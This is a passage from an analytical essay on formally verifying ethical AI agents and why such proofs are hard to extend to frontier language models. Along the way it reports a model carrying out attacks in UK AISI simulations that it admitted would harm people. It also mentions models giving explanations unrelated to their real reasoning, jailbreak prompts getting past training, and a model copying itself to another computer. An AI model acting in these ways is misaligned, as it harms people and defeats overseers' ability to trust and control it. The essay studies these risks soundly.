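That robot is a good candidate, because the proof covers three tasks while the real robot compared five. Suppose the robot goes through its list of tasks, keeps the best one so far, and switches whenever the next one is better. A useful invariant is that the task it is keeping is at least as good as every task it has examined. This is true after the first task. When the robot examines another, one of two things happens:

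- The new task is no better, so the robot keeps the old one and the invariant still holds.
- The new task is better, so the robot switches to it. The old task was at least as good as all the earlier ones, so the new one is too.

The second case assumes that the orderings are not circular, as Bremner and colleagues also had to. With that assumption, these few lines cover any number of tasks. A full proof would also have to show that the robot's code follows this procedure and correctly compares tasks by Asimov's laws, but that is the kind of work Claude did for the libraries.

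Model checking still has a practical advantage when the property is false, because the checker returns a counterexample. A failed attempt at a deductive proof may mean that the property is false, or only that nobody has found the right invariant yet.

AI makes both methods easier to use because it can write the formal models as well as the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Claude worked in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language that engineers often use with a model checker. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that appear only when parallel processes run in certain orders. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but say that it doesn't yet show that the code is correct.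 The example is closer to alignment work than an XML library is, because the toolkit is part of the ordinary software around a frontier model, but it is still about the toolkit rather than what the model does with it.

### Why "does not crash" is easier to state

"Does not crash" means the same thing for an image viewer as for an XML reader. The rules of the processor and the operating system determine whether a program has crashed, and hardly anyone wants a program to crash. Researchers could therefore apply one kind of theorem to 123 libraries without asking anyone what the libraries were for.

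Parts of ethics can go through the same process. Dennis and Fisher's scenario checks are already tests, and a designer could turn one into a theorem by extending it to every case. For the smart home, "evacuate if there is a fire at night" would become "in every belief state that includes a fire, evacuate". A model checker or a deductive proof could establish that a BDI agent does this, because a fire is an entry in its list of beliefs.

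If a language model ran the house, the theorem would have to begin "for every message that reports a fire", and nobody has an exact definition of that set of messages. It includes "the kitchen is full of smoke", but whether it includes "Dad's cooking again, open a window" depends on the family. The fuzz-test theorems avoid this problem because they cover every string of bytes up to the size limit, whatever it means.

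Engineers can sometimes copy a definition from a working program when nobody has written one. Python has a manual but no precise definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and counted a function only after a second agent approved the work. So far they have covered 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

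This method partly answers Dodds's complaint about missing specifications, but only for software that already exists and that people are content to treat as the standard. Ethics has no such program. The nearest substitute would be a record of human judgements, and the people who judged the trolley problem would disagree about what to copy. Even with CPython, someone had to decide to report 418 oddities as bugs rather than copy them as part of the language.

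### What cheaper proof changes for frontier AI

The objection about labour is now much weaker for wrappers. The payment wrapper's argument was short enough to do by hand, but a company's real software might have hundreds of thousands of lines and change every week. A small change can invalidate a proof, so human experts would have fallen behind even if the company could afford them. An AI system can redo the proof for each new release, and the checker will reject the proof if the release breaks the policy.

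When AI makes proofs easier to write, it can also shrink the trusted base, the software that has to be assumed correct. A wrapper depends on its operating system, and the work on compiled code is a step towards proving more of that software correct. A memory-safe Linux would prevent one large class of attacks, although it could still contain errors of logic, such as giving a program a permission it should not have. Easier proofs also make Omohundro's gatekeepers more practical, because his design requires an AI to supply a proof with every solution.

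Making proofs easier to produce does not make the labels on the unmanned aircraft's routes, or a world model, more accurate. Engineers can model a RISC-V processor well because its designers published precise rules for what each instruction does, but nobody has such rules for the patients in a hospital ward.

AI can already write hundreds of thousands of lines of proof about a single program, and it might eventually prove limited properties of neural networks too. But it can prove a property only if the property is true. The claim that a frontier model never helps anyone make a weapon is false if even one prompt gets round its training, and users have regularly found such prompts for earlier models.

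The libraries also had false theorems, and Claude dealt with many of them by fixing the code. In the program that adds up bytes, the fix is to change "stop if i > n" back to "stop if i = n". A language model has no corresponding line to change. Its developers can train it to refuse the prompt that someone found, but they have no invariant to show that the new weights refuse every other prompt of the same kind, so the theorem may still be false.

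## How researchers have judged the tradition's prospects

The people who verify ethical agents have written about the limits of their own work, and they are more cautious than a reader of their theorems might expect. AI safety researchers argue about the much broader subject of formal methods in general. The two sets of judgements should be kept separate, because someone can think it is hopeless to verify a language model and have no opinion about verifying an ethical agent that controls an unmanned aircraft.

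### Eleven systems, mostly without learning

In June 2024, about 30 researchers, including Dennis and Fisher, spent five days discussing how to build reliable autonomous systems. Farrell and colleagues published the conclusions two years later. Ethics was one of many topics, so the conclusions are about verifying autonomous systems in general.

The discussions drew on eleven systems, including a triage assistant for a hospital emergency department and a drone that puts out fires. Farrell and colleagues list machine learning as "not central" to eight of them. Of the other three, an underwater vehicle uses neural networks to interpret sonar, the drone has to recognize a fire from camera images, and a nuclear inspection robot can use only as much machine learning as its industry allows. Researchers who work on examples like these rarely have to deal with machine learning, which is what makes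 frontier systems so hard to verify.

Farrell and colleagues are not optimistic about verifying learned components. They write that these are hard to verify with traditional methods because they are opaque and highly sensitive to their data. Tools can already prove properties of individual neural networks, and researchers have verified those on an underwater vehicle. But nobody has a general way to turn such a proof into a guarantee about the whole system.

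One of their examples shows why this is hard. A car's vision system detects a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus, and the car classifies it as a pedestrian crossing the road. A proof that the network reliably detects human figures would not prevent this, because the network did detect one. In another example, a car misreads a give-way sign. Mistaking it for a stop sign does little harm, while mistaking it for a 30 mph limit may send the car straight into a junction, but an accuracy figure counts each mistake as one error.

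For such systems, they suggest a *safety shell*, a BDI agent that supervises a learned controller, intercepts unsafe actions and substitutes its own. A shell could steer an aircraft that had lost its brakes, whereas the payment wrapper could only block actions. But it would need the positions of people and other aircraft, which would probably come from the kind of perception software that mistook the bus for a pedestrian.

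Farrell and colleagues also warn that engineers who constrain a machine clumsily may end up with one that is "safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous". They advise against assuming that formal methods are always the answer. Proofs may suit some components or decision-making layers, while other parts need tests, simulation or monitoring. They ask whether AI should sometimes be confined to parts of a system that are not safety-critical. This advice is sensible for a factory but harder to follow with a general-purpose agent, because people want it to make the decisions.

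Their timetable for future work is long.

| Period | What they hope to have |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | shared case studies, standard terminology, scoring schemes, templates for evidence |
| 10 to 20 years | languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees, automatically generated monitors, reusable safety arguments, compatible tools |
| More than 20 years | systems that verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, certified systems that combine learned and symbolic parts |

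Frontier models are already in use, but certified systems with learned parts are in the last row of the timetable. The timetable may overestimate how long the technical work will take, since the discussions behind it took place before AI could write millions of lines of proof. But better provers will do little to speed up the work on terminology and regulation, which depends on people reaching agreement. Farrell and colleagues mention large language models only to warn about how much energy they consume.

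### Toy examples and missing benchmarks

In their 2026 workshop paper *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan are blunter about their own field, writing that machine ethics "has been slow to engage with LLMs" and that toy examples are typical of it. Researchers have tended to propose a design and try it on a small prototype. Many of these designs implement a particular theory from moral philosophy, so researchers have mostly asked how faithfully the designs do so. Dennis and colleagues list formal verification as one way to answer that question, citing the proofs about the aircraft and the walking robot.

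Those proofs do not show which of two ethical agents is better. Comparing agents requires a shared set of test problems, and machine ethics has no established one. One group crowdsourced dilemmas in ordinary English, and another wrote conflicts of values for a robot that cares for the elderly, but a program cannot use either set directly. Others have added moral annotations to fifteen text-based adventure games, or built a simulated energy grid in which agents must share power ethically. As far as Dennis and colleagues know, nobody uses any of these outside the team that made it.

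They also think that the field's closeness to moral philosophy has led it to focus uncritically on dilemmas. Their example is Hal, the diabetic who might steal insulin from Carla, which was also the main case in the planning study that Dennis wrote with Kolker and others. Dennis and colleagues now point out that the machine in this story would only advise Hal, who would break into the house himself. The right action for a person may also be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances, so a method that finds the best action for Hal does not necessarily find the best action for a robot.

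People who are thinking of deploying a machine usually have simpler questions, such as whether a household robot will interrupt its task to stop a child from falling down the stairs, or whether a medical system will put the patient's welfare ahead of its designers' sponsorship deals with drug companies. Dennis and colleagues call this basic moral competence, and say that machine ethics has not studied it enough. That seems slightly overstated, since the experiment in which a robot kept "humans" out of a hole was a test of exactly this kind. But it is a serious admission, because AI laboratories routinely test their models for ordinary honesty and harmlessness, and in this respect they are ahead of machine ethics.

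### Moral judgements and moral choices

Dennis and colleagues also criticize the ethical tests that other researchers have written for language models, and this criticism is useful for alignment. They distinguish between evaluating the moral qualities of an option, comparing options, and choosing one. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a photo of a former partner and asks for pornographic images. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it retrieves the information that revenge porn is wrong, and a moral choice if it refuses to create the images. Most of the tests measure judgements. One adapts questionnaires from moral psychology and asks the model whether it agrees with their statements.

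In UK AISI's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks that it said, when asked, would harm real people, which shows how much the distinction between moral judgement and choice can matter. It would have got full marks on a test of moral judgement. The tradition's proofs are about choices, which are the right thing to examine, but they only cover agents simple enough to check.

Another difficulty is that whoever writes a dilemma has already picked out what matters. If the text mentions a child on the stairs, a model that reads it doesn't have to notice the child. Dennis and colleagues want tests in which the machine must work out from realistic information that it faces an ethical choice. Their criticism applies equally to the tradition's own proofs. For example, the aircraft's agent never had to notice the airport worker, because the planner had already included "people"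 in the label.

Researchers also describe two results that give reason for caution about relying on what a model says about ethics. In a test based on 709 fables and short stories, even strong models sometimes contradicted their earlier answers when the choice was framed differently. In another, based on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, instructions in the system prompt had only a limited effect on which values a model prioritized. A company that wants to rank privacy above convenience can change one line of a BDI agent's ranking and verify the result. It can put the same ranking in a language model's prompt, but these findings suggest that the model may not follow it, though newer models may do better.

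Results like these also go out of date quickly. A laboratory may change a model's weights, safety rules or hidden instructions without changing its name, so a test from March may not describe the model that people use in May. Dennis and colleagues recommend that testers record the date and full configuration, save the model's answers, and repeat the test to measure how much its behaviour has changed. With a BDI agent, engineers can keep the program fixed or run the checker again when they change it.

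Dennis and colleagues' claim that researchers on language models show little concern for reasons is less convincing, because their own survey includes counterexamples. One dataset, in six languages, records the principles and other factors behind people's moral choices, and is used to test whether models can identify them. Another dataset, of everyday dilemmas, lists the values at stake in each action. Dennis and colleagues also say, more fairly, that nobody has a benchmark for the quality of explanations.

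Some researchers would like a benchmark that considers a machine's reasons, partly because many ethical questions have no single correct answer. A tester who disagrees with a machine's choice might still accept it as competent after reading its reasons. This would work well for a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, whose reasons determine what it does. But a language model can give excellent reasons that had nothing to do with its choice, as Claude did when it explained its arithmetic using a method it hadn't used. A benchmark that rewarded good explanations could therefore favor models that explain well, whether or not their explanations reflect how they choose.

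### Verdicts on formal methods in general

Few alignment researchers seem to have assessed the verification tradition by name. Critics and defenders of guaranteed-safe AI, such as Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann, argued about world models and proofs for powerful AI, not about ethical agents, so their conclusions apply to the tradition only where the two kinds of work share a weakness.

Much recent support for formal methods in AI safety is for using them to protect the software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues for verification partly because people cannot fully monitor what AI agents do, and agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make verification practical for much more software. The agenda says that proofs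 cannot eliminate every risk but can secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components.

RAND, an American research organization, took up a similar question in June 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the study considers whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Either answer would leave open whether anyone can verify an ethical choice, because the study's question is about computers and networks.

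*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a project of this kind called Keystone, which ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds. Its team, which includes researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, is building software that runs a language model for users, along with computer-checked proofs that the software works correctly. Queries from different customers may share a chip, so a fault in the software could break the isolation between them. An attacker who shut the software down could cut off businesses and governments that depend on the model. ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker can verify whatever an AI writes. But verifying this software does not prevent the model from giving harmful advice.

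Supporters of such work have good reasons not to try to verify the model itself. Researchers have proved facts about the performance of tiny transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Even on a toy task, the computation needed for the proofs rose almost with the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much computation, and a frontier model also has many more layers and a much harder task.

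This argument does not apply to the tradition's own agents, which have no weights to analyse, but doubts about specifications apply to them as much as to frontier models. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the property one wants, the specification, the implementation and reality, and finds a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. A proof closes the gap between specification and implementation, but in ethics the gap between what people want and what they specify is usually wider.

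For this reason, many who still favour formal methods treat a proof as one layer of defence among several. Even when the proof is correct, an attacker may find a mistake in the specification or learn a secret from how long a computer takes to respond. The layer can still be very valuable. For instance, if a model tries to copy itself to another computer, verified remote-login software could block one of its routes.

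*funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* proposes an international fellowship in "AI safety via formal methods". Its fellows would learn to use AI-enabled formal methods to protect critical infrastructure and take those skills back to their home countries. A fellow could complete this training without ever specifying an ethical choice, although the phrase "AI safety" might suggest a link to machine ethics.

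### Whether to specify human values at all

Experience with large proofs suggests, more radically, that engineers should try to keep human values out of the top-level specification. Complicated specifications tend to produce complicated programs, and a proof has to cover both. It may also have to cover every pair of requirements that could interact. Twenty requirements form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. In the home robot's rulebook, a single pair was enough to produce a contradiction. Human values are especially ill-suited to specification because nothing in their evolution required them to be readable by a computer.

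Engineers can sometimes avoid specifying a complicated part by proving something about a larger system that contains it. For example, a proof about a program written in the language C normally depends on a long definition of what C means, and that definition may contain mistakes. If engineers also verify the compiler and state the final theorem about the machine code, the definition becomes an intermediate step that nobody has to trust. Any mistake in it either makes the proof fail or makes no difference to what the machine does.

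By analogy, engineers might prove that an AI achieves some larger goal, and treat its understanding of people as an intermediate step. But a larger goal that leaves people out is hard to find. C can disappear from the theorem about the C program because the engineers only care what the machine does. The smart home is meant to get people out of a fire, so a theorem about it would still have to mention them, however large a system it covered. An AI that met a goal with no mention of people might well harm them in the process.

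The same reasoning is more useful as an argument for removing ethical theories, rather than people, from the top-level specification. The smart home's designers used the principle of double effect, which is complicated enough that they got it wrong. "Evacuate whenever there is a fire" is much simpler. If they had made the evacuation rule the requirement and double effect an intermediate step, they would have tried to prove that the theory leads to evacuation, and the proof would have failed for a fire at night. This is very close to the scenario checks that Dennis and Fisher recommend, so ordinary software verification offers some support for their approach.

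### The Singapore Consensus

The broader AI safety community now also uses the vocabulary of verification. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which sets out priorities for AI safety research, divides the development of trustworthy systems into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification. Research on monitoring and intervention comes afterwards, under the heading of control.

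Specification and validation mean defining the system's purpose, while verification means assessing whether it works as specified. Dennis and Fisher divide their checks into nearly the same two categories. But this definition of verification is much broader than theirs, because it also covers a laboratory testing a model against its published principles. The heading therefore does not imply an endorsement of model checking.

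The more formal ideas seem to have come from members of the planning committee. Three of the eight, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, had co-written the guaranteed-safe AI proposal the year before, and a fourth, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University, works on the theory and verification of programs. The committee included none of the researchers who had proved properties of ethical aircraft and robots.

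### Citations, joint papers and workshops

Machine ethicists read alignment research. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* cites Iason Gabriel's 2020 essay on values and alignment, a long survey of the alignment field, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, and a paper Russell co-wrote on robots that learn what a person wants by cooperating with them. Dennis and colleagues say that the two fields intersect. They also say that researchers who teach moral behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, often call their work value alignment instead of machine ethics.

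Interest in the other direction is less evident. The guaranteed-safe AI proposal does not draw on the tradition, as its reference list shows, though Dennis and colleagues do not cite the proposal either.

A few people have worked across the two fields. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the risks of advanced AI, co-authored *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) with Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Winfield, among others. This is the clearest case of direct collaboration, but it predates today's language models, and co-authorship doesn't show whether he thinks their proofs will scale. Slavkovik also co-wrote a 2025 paper on problems that machine ethics and alignment share when they aggregate different views. Calinescu's ARIA project also connects the fields.

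In a 2024 paper, Dennis, Quan and two colleagues used symbolic methods to refine the ethical explanations that language models give. This is a more modest use of logic than the aircraft proofs, because it improves a model's explanations without guaranteeing anything about its behavior. It may also be more practical, since a symbolic method can examine the text of an explanation without access to the network that produced it.

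The 2024 meeting on reliable autonomous systems did little to bring the fields together. Farrell and colleagues list 31 organizers and participants, none of whom gave an AI laboratory as their employer. One worked for a software company, one for the French aerospace research agency, and the rest for universities and research institutes.

It therefore seems that alignment researchers have rarely judged the tradition because they have had little contact with it, rather than because they reject it. The lack of benchmarks probably contributes, since a researcher who wanted to know whether an ethical ranking or a BDI safety shell improves on ordinary training would have no accepted set of problems on which to compare them. Dennis and colleagues want machine ethicists to create one together, and point out how much image recognition and automated theorem proving gained from theirs. If those problems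 could test language models as well as rule-based agents, researchers in both fields could measure their methods on the same cases.
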